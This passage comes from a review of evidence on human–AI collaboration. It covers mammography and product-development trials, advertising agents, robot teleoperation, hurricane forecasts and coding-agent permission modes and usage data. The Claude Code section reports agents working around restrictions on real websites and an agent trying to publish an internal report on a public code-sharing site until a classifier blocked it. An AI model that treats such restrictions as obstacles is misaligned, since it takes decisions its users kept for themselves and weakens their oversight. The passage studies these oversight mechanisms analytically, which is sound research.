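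People in the fact-checking experiment also gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky attributed this more to people's overconfidence in their own judgment than to distrust of the AI. If that is right, publishing better accuracy figures for the AI will only partly solve the problem, because people also need to learn how often they themselves are wrong.

Other experiments have found heavy over-reliance on AI. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review one in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Accuracy also fell among more experienced readers, but by less.

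A single habit can produce both of these seemingly conflicting findings. Suppose a radiologist always gives the AI half the weight it deserves. If her own reading suggests a 40% chance of disease and a mistaken AI estimates 95%, she ends up at 74% and makes an error she would have avoided alone. Yet on average she still relies on the AI too little. Researchers will therefore find over-reliance if they give her many wrong suggestions, and under-reliance if they give her mostly good ones.

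People may also put in less effort when an AI helps them. Participants in the fact-checking experiment worked less hard when the AI was confident. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which recruiters with a better AI read job applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A more accurate AI can therefore make a person's contribution worse as well as less necessary.

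Language models have not removed the problem. In a 2024 trial that Margondai and colleagues also review, physicians diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a statistically insignificant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its answers were evidently good enough to help, so the physicians either failed to get them or didn't accept them. GPT-4 is far behind current models, and the trial can't show how physicians would work with a newer one. But if they used a better model in the same way, the model's advantage over the pair would grow.

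## Field trials and a robotics competition

Field trials compare ways of working while people do their real jobs or similar work. Large trials in breast screening, product development and advertising all lacked a condition in which the AI worked alone, so they can't test for synergy. The advertising trial also lacked a condition in which the person worked alone, so it can't test for augmentation either.

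### Reading mammograms in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. Researchers at Lund University wanted to know whether an AI could pick out the ones that need a second reader. In the MASAI trial, between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual double reading or reading with AI support.

In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious areas, and radiologists turned these marks on after looking at the images themselves. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists, and only radiologists could decide to recall a woman for more tests.

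The AI decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram, and the radiologists interpreted it. Parasuraman and colleagues had proposed this kind of design in 2000, with a separate level of automation for each function. The comparison was demanding because in about 92% of cases one radiologist with the AI had to match two without it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the main results. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading (p = 0.031). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) gives interim results for the first 80,000 women. With AI support, radiologists did 46,345 readings instead of 83,231, a cut of 44%. At 50 mammograms an hour, that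 would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work. But the researchers counted readings and didn't time them, so the saving would be smaller if radiologists took longer over each image when they were the only reader.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These were 12% less common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The researchers wanted to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the result narrowly met that goal.

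The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with AI support and 262 without. AI-supported screening therefore found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. Finding either kind still raises the share of cancers detected, because every cancer found at screening counts as a success. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and the low-grade, non-invasive kind that is most likely to be harmless did not increase. That is reassuring, but only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

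### How the risk score divides the work

The interim results show how the cancers were distributed among the risk scores.

| AI risk score | Readers | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The score estimates risk, not difficulty, but in screening the two go together. For mammograms scored 1 to 7, the right decision is almost always to clear the woman. At a score of 10, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 women, so it would be unacceptable either to clear them all or to recall them all. Somebody has to judge each of these cases, and a second opinion is most valuable here.

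This resembles the best policy in the fact-checking experiment, in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. The Swedish version is more cautious because a radiologist still reads every mammogram. Lång and colleagues cite legal and ethical uncertainty about letting an AI read alone. By their figures, mammograms scored 1 to 7 made up about two thirds of the readings radiologists still did. If the AI had cleared all of those mammograms alone, the trial could have missed up to six of the 244 cancers found in the AI-supported group. Whether the time saved would justify missing those cancers depends partly on what else the radiologists could do with it.

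The data also partly show what the AI would have done alone. It flagged the riskiest 1% or so of mammograms, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the interim data, radiologists recalled 189 of 490 flagged women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Automatically recalling every flagged woman would have added 301 women to the 861 recalled in the whole group. This is a good argument against automatic recall at this threshold, but an AI working alone with a different threshold or a newer program might do better than radiologists with the AI. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could test updated software on them. Running an AI on the control group's images would come close to supplying the missing comparison.

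In the laboratory experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, wrong suggestions from a supposed AI badly misled radiologists. The Swedish radiologists evidently didn't just follow high scores. They recalled 416 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10, and the AI-supported group had only slightly more false alarms (772) than the control group (765). Excessive trust in a low score would be harder to notice, because the missed cancer would appear only later. The interval cancers are the best check on this, but their wide confidence interval does not rule out some harm.

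The researchers had hoped that the scores would influence radiologists. Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scoring cases should raise fewer false alarms there, and knowing that it is common among high-scoring cases should help them miss fewer cancers. Hernström and colleagues contrast their 29% increase in detection with two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, where AI support increased it by only 4–5% over double reading. Those studies used different software and applied it differently, for example by sending suspicious cases to a meeting of radiologists.

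The increase was also larger in the full trial than the 20% in the interim results. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI as they found out which recalled women had cancer. Chance could also explain the change. All the readings took place at one Swedish centre, with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists, so a clinic with less experienced staff might not get the same results.

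### Developing products at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) describes a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In mid-2024, 791 employees spent a day developing new ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI, but did not test the AI by itself. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The AI was a chat tool built on GPT-4, so people decided what to ask it and what to submit.

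Experts scored the quality of each proposal without knowing how it was produced. The table shows each group's average quality relative to people working alone without AI, and its chance of producing a proposal in the top tenth.

| Group | Proposals | Quality (standard deviations) | Chance of reaching the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
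| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

Individuals with AI did significantly better than individuals without it, which is augmentation. They also did about as well as pairs without AI. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.24). The AI and a human colleague seem to have contributed some of the same things.

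The content of the proposals supports this. Without AI, research staff working alone leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Employees who rarely developed products gained almost nothing from working in a pair without AI (0.02 standard deviations), but gained 0.32 standard deviations from working alone with AI. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, the AI supplied a capacity that these employees would otherwise have depended on a colleague for.

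A company looking for a few exceptional ideas might still prefer pairs with AI, because they were significantly more likely to reach the top tenth than people working alone without AI. Their advantage over one person with AI narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061), and the evidence for an advantage over pairs without AI was weaker (p = 0.19).

The researchers also measured how well people produced ideas separately from how well they chose among them. Every person or pair produced five ideas, selected one and developed it. AI raised the average quality of the five ideas without narrowing the gap between the best and the worst. It didn't help people choose the best one. Pairs without AI selected their best idea about 50% of the time, and pairs with AI did so about 37% of the time. Random selection would succeed 20% of the time. The groups with AI still ended up with better ideas because they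 had a better set to choose from.

The researchers conclude that human judgment remains valuable for selecting ideas. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that people chose less well after generating ideas with AI. The AI's approval may have made them less critical, or they may have known the ideas less thoroughly. The experiment can't show that people choose better than an AI, because no group left the choice to the AI and participants may never have asked it which idea was best. To test that, researchers would have to give people and an AI the same sets of ideas and compare their selections.

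The lack of an AI-alone group makes the overall result harder to interpret too. Many participants submitted proposals in which more than three quarters of the sentences came from the AI. They may have used their expertise to write the prompts and decide what to keep, or the AI might have done as well from the task description alone. The experiment also covered only one day of remote work, mostly between people who didn't know each other, and used a model that is now old.

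### Making advertisements with an agent

The tool at Procter & Gamble responded to people's requests. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested an agent that could also act without being asked. They recruited 2,234 people online, randomly paired each with another person or a GPT-4o agent, and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a real think tank's annual report.

Partners worked on the same advertisement at the same time and could chat as they worked. The agent could send messages, rewrite the text, and choose or generate images. Every ten seconds the software prompted it to take one of these actions or wait. Only the person could submit the finished advertisement. The system is mixed-initiative, and this trial comes closest of the three to flexible autonomy because nobody fixed the division of labour in advance.

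People with an agent submitted 50% more advertisements each than people with a human partner. That doesn't show that the agent augmented people's work, since a person working alone might have been faster than either. Human pairs were also at a disadvantage because both members had to confirm every submission. The totals imply that each human pair submitted about 7.6 advertisements and each person with an agent about 5.8, so replacing one of the two people with an agent saved labour but reduced the team's output.

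Independent raters scored the text from human-agent teams 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them nearly five million times. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or the time readers spent on the report. Advertisements with better text tended to get more clicks, so a team that left the writing to the agent and the images to the person might do better than the average team in the experiment, though nobody assigned the work that way.

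The researchers recorded every message and edit, so they could see how the division of labour changed during a session. When someone praised the agent's work, the agent's share of the text was 6.6 percentage points higher in the minutes that followed. Praise between two people had no significant effect of this kind. People apparently discovered what the agent was good at and then left more of it to the agent, without a formal transfer of control. Those who delegated more got better text but not better images, and their advertisements were more alike. But people chose how much to delegate, so delegation may not have caused these differences.

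Ju and Aral's other paper, *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (2025), covers only the 1,258 people who worked with an agent. Its dates and numbers match those of the larger experiment, so it is a further analysis of one group rather than an independent confirmation. The researchers had instructed each agent to show randomly chosen personality traits. The worst combination was an extraverted person with an agent told to be conscientious, which lowered the quality of the advertisements by 0.39 standard deviations. In the three worst combinations, the agent questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more. Ju and Aral suggest that this compliance may have contributed to the poor results. If so, giving an agent freedom to act is of limited use when it defers too easily to its partner.

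### A robot, an operator and a hose

The US defence research agency DARPA held its Virtual Robotics Challenge in 2013. Each team's operator remotely controlled the same simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to walk over rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose, with five versions of each task. DARPA limited how much data teams could send, to encourage them to make their robots more autonomous.

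Johnson and colleagues were on the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition team, which used coactive design. They accepted a penalty for sending more data so that the operator could stay involved. Their team won with 52 points out of 60. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, although both teams' robots fell 12 times.

In the hose task, the robot walked and kept its balance, and the operator recognised the hose. The operator dragged a virtual hose into place on a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the robot planned its steps from the virtual hose's position. Either the operator or the robot could position the robot's hand. The team had recorded sequences of movements, called scripts. The operator could pause a script, correct it, replay a step or skip one, so the robot could carry out the same script alone or under close supervision, and the operator could switch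 at any point.

Over the five attempts, the team used about 50 scripts, half of which ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused scripts nine times per attempt to check the robot's progress and made seven corrections. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time by trying again, making adjustments or using another method.

One of those other methods was to control the arm joint by joint. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen, which was much easier. The other 1% used the joint controls. A designer who went by frequency of use would have removed these controls, but Johnson and colleagues report that three of the five attempts would have failed without them.

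These records are good evidence that the operator's ability to step in was useful to this team. They can't show that coactive design caused the victory, because the teams also differed in their engineers, their walking software and how they spent the nine months of preparation. The scores don't record how the other teams divided decisions between operator and robot, and some may have arrived at similar designs using other methods. Johnson and colleagues say that a creative designer could have invented the same features without their method. They were also reporting on their own method and team. To isolate the method's effect, researchers would need several comparable teams, with some randomly assigned to use it. To test a single feature, such as joint-level control, they could have the same operators attempt the task with and without it.

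The institute's team also did well with a physical robot, coming second in the finals in June 2015 to a team from the South Korean university KAIST. Both teams completed all eight tasks, and KAIST was about six minutes faster. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was a fluke of the simulation, but it doesn't show how much of the team's success was due to the design method rather than its skill.

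### Comparing the field with the laboratory

In all four cases a person had the final say, whether on the recall, the proposal, the advertisement or the robot's next movement. Both trials that measured augmentation found it. The gain for individuals at Procter & Gamble, 0.37 standard deviations, was smaller than the average augmentation in both of Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled analyses (0.64 in 2024 and 0.53 in 2026), though results varied widely between the experiments in those analyses.

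None of this contradicts the average loss found in tests for synergy. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) calls the gap between the hopes for collaboration and the experimental results a "performance paradox". Much of the apparent conflict between field and laboratory comes from the choice of baseline. A hospital wants to know whether AI support is better than its current practice, and the Swedish trial provides good evidence on that. Only a comparison with the AI alone could show whether the hospital still needs a radiologist for every mammogram. That comparison would mean little in the hose task, because the robot couldn't recognise the hose and the operator couldn't keep the robot upright.

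The Swedish trial differs more clearly from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays, in which seeing an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The Swedish radiologists used their AI for many months, on the normal mix of patients, and could learn what happened to the women they recalled. The trial also used AI to direct the second reader to the riskiest cases, which fits Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that dividing cases between radiologists and AI works better than giving radiologists AI advice on every case. But the trial introduced the scores, the marks and the new division of reading together, so it can't show which change led to the additional cancers being found. A trial that kept the division but hid the scores and marks from some radiologists could separate their effects.

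Laboratory measures of synergy usually leave out how much work people do. If the Swedish radiologists had found the same number of cancers with and without the AI, a comparison of accuracy would have shown no benefit, even though they did 44% fewer readings with it.

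## Systems in use and what their users report

Coding agents provide by far the most data on how people share decisions with an agent at work, because the software can log every approval and interruption. An Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code, from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. By comparison, Electric Elves had ten heavy users, all members of the group that built it. But users of a commercial agent choose their own settings, the company chooses which figures to publish, and researchers rarely compare these users with people doing the same work without the agent.

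### How settings divide the decisions

Claude Code edits files, runs commands and connects to the internet on a developer's behalf. According to Anthropic's documentation, a permission mode determines which of these actions the agent may take without asking.

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reads files and proposes changes | Whether to accept the plan |
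| Manual | Little beyond reading | Most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Also edits files in the project folder | Most other commands |
| Auto | Whatever a second AI model, the classifier, allows | Actions the user has marked "ask" |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Very little |

Users can add rules for particular actions. A "deny" rule blocks an action in every mode, much like the prohibitions Friday's users could set. An "ask" rule triggers a prompt even in auto mode.

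An approval prompt stops the agent until the person answers, so an inattentive person delays the work. If the agent instead runs until somebody interrupts it, an inattentive person may not notice a problem in time to stop the action. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, manual mode is close to level 5, and an agent that runs until interrupted is at level 6 or above.

The product combines several kinds of flexible autonomy. The user can switch modes with a key press during a session, which is adjustable autonomy in Barnes and colleagues' sense. The agent can also hand a decision back by asking a question, as Friday did. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the software returns to manual approval. This is adaptive automation, although it is triggered by the agent's difficulty rather than the operator's workload.

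### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

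Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each step in advance and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction regardless of how they supervised the agent.

The people with 750 sessions are also unusual. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so these people averaged at least about five sessions a day. They may have been more willing than most to trust an agent from the start. To separate learning from this selection effect, researchers would need to compare heavy users' later sessions with their own first 50.

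The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Because the growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites an estimate from the research organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's figure describes how long a person would need, and an agent may finish the same task much faster. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to stop supervising an agent.

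Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The models improved during those months, so the figures don't show that intervening less led to better work.

People supervise long jobs less closely than short ones. Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks are not always more dangerous. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true percentages are probably lower.

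### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic categorized the reasons behind a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
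| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | The person wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

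Many of these stops fit the models of handover. A person's answer is most useful when the agent can't know what they prefer, as is often true when choosing between approaches. Stops for missing access reflect a hard dependency, because the agent can't continue without it. But if a third of interruptions, the largest group, supply context or corrections, some probably answer a question that the agent should have asked earlier. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

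The company's design choices also affect how often the agent asks questions. According to current documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. If Claude asked fewer questions after auto mode became the default, that would therefore be weak evidence that it had become better at judging when to ask.

An agent can also fail to hand a decision back at all. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of the cases Anthropic reviewed, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A restriction often means that someone has kept a decision for themselves, so an agent that treats it as a technical obstacle takes authority that nobody gave it. These are selected incidents, so they can't show how often this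 happens in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case inside the company. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Claude had not recognised that this decision belonged to someone else, but a separate classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

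### Whether approval is a real decision

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic suggests that many people approve individual actions by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this, because most requests are probably harmless.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes a separate AI agent that reviews requests from the coding agent Codex. In an illustrative 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area where Codex needs no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those 7 and asked the user about the other 3, whereas manual mode would have interrupted the user 720 times. The reviewing agent approved 99% of requests, an even higher share than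 Claude Code's users did, so a reviewer should be judged by which requests it rejects.

In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They also ran the auto mode classifier on the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
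|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 89.6%, so the testers could have added very little to the classifier. Their attention also declined during a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

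A developer protecting their own code might be more careful than a paid tester with nothing to lose. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to support a change to its product. Still, the gap is so large that accounting for these objections is unlikely to reverse it. The decline over a session also fits what Endsley says about people who supervise automation that rarely fails.

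Frequent approval prompts can also lead people to stop supervising. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or told the software not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Horvitz's calculation predicts something like this when questions are too burdensome. Requiring approval for everything may therefore leave people with less control over the few actions that matter.

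Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the comparison excludes unflagged sessions.

The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people take more care over decisions about the direction of the work. An agent also presents a plan once but may ask for permission dozens of times, so the person has more attention to give the plan.

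### More code for each reviewer

Software companies want to know whether agents increase output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

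Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and estimated what would have happened anyway from colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%, and the rest of the gain came as people used it more.

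The size of the effect is uncertain. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the 5% level. Productive developers may also use AI more because they have more to do. Conditions at the company were unusually favourable too, with unlimited access to AI tools and many new code repositories. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the increase was 12% and not significant.

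The median size of pull requests rose from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew at least as fast as the total number of pull requests. Both changes make it less likely that developers gamed the measure to meet the target, but they don't show how much the additional code was worth.

Human review did not keep up with the company's total pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

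| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because volume also grew, the number without review rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after allowing for their size.

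This is the cascading that Johnson and colleagues describe, in which handing over one task creates another. The agents took over much of the coding, which gave people more to check, and the company then handed much of the checking to other software. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality. But this is a crude measure, and it misses code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

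Public software projects show less consistent signs of the same problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with AI involvement. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. For "fleet operators", who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so part of the gap can't be due to agents.

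Running several agents at once is becoming common. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who gave Codex a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Scerri and colleagues' handover model leaves out competing requests to the same person, which matters more for people running several agents than it did for users of Friday.

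Johnston and colleagues, who work for OpenAI or under contract to it, measure how much people delegate. They report that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. That output is text and code from the models, so the increase does not mean the researcher became 50 times as productive.

### Forecasting hurricanes

Hurricane forecasting has a public record of how well people and an AI do at the same task. The US National Hurricane Center publishes official forecasts of each storm's path, which anyone can compare with those of individual models once the storm has passed. The official forecasts are joint work, because the forecasters consult many computer models, including one from Google DeepMind.

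Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) ranks forecasts of storms' paths in the 2025 Atlantic season. DeepMind's model came first and the official forecast second. The corrected consensus, which blends the best physics-based models and adjusts for their known errors, came third. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* quotes the Hurricane Center's own assessment that DeepMind's model also beat the official forecast in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead.

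In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry reports that DeepMind's model again predicted storms' paths better than the official forecast in the 2026 season up to 6 September, by as much as 30% at five days. It predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecast. With many models competing, one will always look best in hindsight, and a forecaster can't know beforehand which, but a second strong season makes luck a much less likely explanation.

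In predicting a storm's path, the forecasters and their models together did worse than the best model alone, so there was no synergy. It is less clear whether there was augmentation. The official forecast beat the older consensus in 2025, but the forecasters could also see DeepMind's results, and nobody issued official forecasts made without those results.

Measures of accuracy over a season, such as five-day path error, also leave out part of a forecaster's job. Forecasters try to avoid swinging the official path back and forth with each update, because people are making plans around it, and a model has no such constraint. Forecasters also still decide what path and strength to publish, how to explain the uncertainty, and where the danger justifies a warning.

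Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in October 2025, is the best-known case of forecasters using the model. Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025) reports that forecasts were uncertain in the days before landfall, but one model got it exactly right. Google DeepMind, the developer, presents its model's contribution to the official forecast as a success in *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center better predict Hurricane Melissa* (2026). It may well have been, but the season-long record is better evidence because it also includes storms that would not make good publicity.

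The forecasters could probably improve their predicted paths by giving the model more weight. Learning when to overrule the model would be harder, because there are so few storms to learn from.

### An agent that chooses the electricity tariff

Usage logs seldom record how people feel about an agent's mistakes. A research group at Southampton and Nottingham studied this in people's homes, using an agent that could switch a household's electricity tariff. The tariffs were hypothetical, set in a future market where prices change often, but the agent used live measurements of each household's consumption. *A Field Study of Human-Agent Interaction for Electricity Tariff Switching*, an early paper from the project, noted that nobody had yet tested such agents in a field trial.

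In *Tariff agent*, Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2016) report on two prototypes. Users could choose at any time between an agent that only made suggestions, a semi-autonomous agent and a fully autonomous one.

One of the group's trials ran for six weeks in 12 households. People had to decide how much to delegate to the agent without knowing exactly how much electricity they would use, and they balanced checking on it against taking control themselves. Alan and colleagues found that people stayed engaged with the system even though it sometimes made mistakes, and that they tended to take responsibility when an automated decision turned out badly.

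Taking responsibility may have kept people from abandoning the agent after its first mistake. Someone who chose full autonomy has a reason to think about changing the setting. But the same tendency could benefit a company whose agent performs badly, if customers blame themselves for trusting it. Customers who could have taken control may not have had enough information to know when to do so.

The studies suggest that people can accept flexible autonomy and may like it. They can't show that people would have been less engaged with a fixed level of autonomy, because both prototypes let users change the level whenever they wanted. The samples were also small, and the results came from looking for recurring themes in what people said and did.

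### How much control workers say they want

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked a much larger group about agents that most of its members had not yet used. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks done on a computer. Participants rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. The researchers also asked 52 AI experts what agents could already do.

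They introduced the Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a person needs to be involved.

| Level | The person's part |
|---|---|
| H1 | None; the agent does everything |
| H2 | Minimal input at a few points |
| H3 | Equal partnership, better than either alone |
| H4 | Input that the agent needs to succeed |
| H5 | Continuous involvement |

Workers most often chose H3 in 47 of the 104 occupations. In 47.5% of tasks, they chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary. They agreed with the experts in 26.9% and chose a lower level in the remaining quarter. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5. The experts most often chose H1 for 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents.

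These answers are workers' estimates of how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively" if an AI system assisted. That isn't quite the same as how much control they want, though the answers are often treated that way. Someone could want to be rid of a task and still think that an AI would need a lot of help with it. H3 also appeared as "moderate" collaboration, in the middle of a five-point scale, a natural choice for anyone who is unsure. And although the definition of H3 includes synergy, a worker who chooses it has only predicted that a partnership would work well.

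Workers also rated how much they would want an AI to do each task for them if it could do it completely. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of all tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in the arts, design and media. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. When workers described how they imagined using AI, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. Their most common concern was that they couldn't trust AI to be accurate or reliable.

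Shao and colleagues then compared these wishes with actual chatbot use. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of Anthropic's chatbot in December 2024 and January 2025. The share may be low because these workers don't yet have suitable tools, but it could also be low because their occupations employ few people.

Workers in the survey often favoured an equal partnership, while experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approval in over 40% of sessions. These are different groups of people, and the survey took place before most workers had used such agents. Workers who distrust an agent's reliability might delegate more after using a reliable one, or they might never start using it and so never appear in the company's data.

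The survey and the usage logs may also conflict less than they appear to. A developer can play a large part in the work without approving any commands, by rejecting a plan, letting the agent carry out a better one and interrupting when it goes wrong. The survey asked about whole tasks, such as analysing a loan application, and a person can be a partner in such a task without sharing in every step. Usage logs mostly count steps, so someone who still controls the important choices can appear to have handed over the job.
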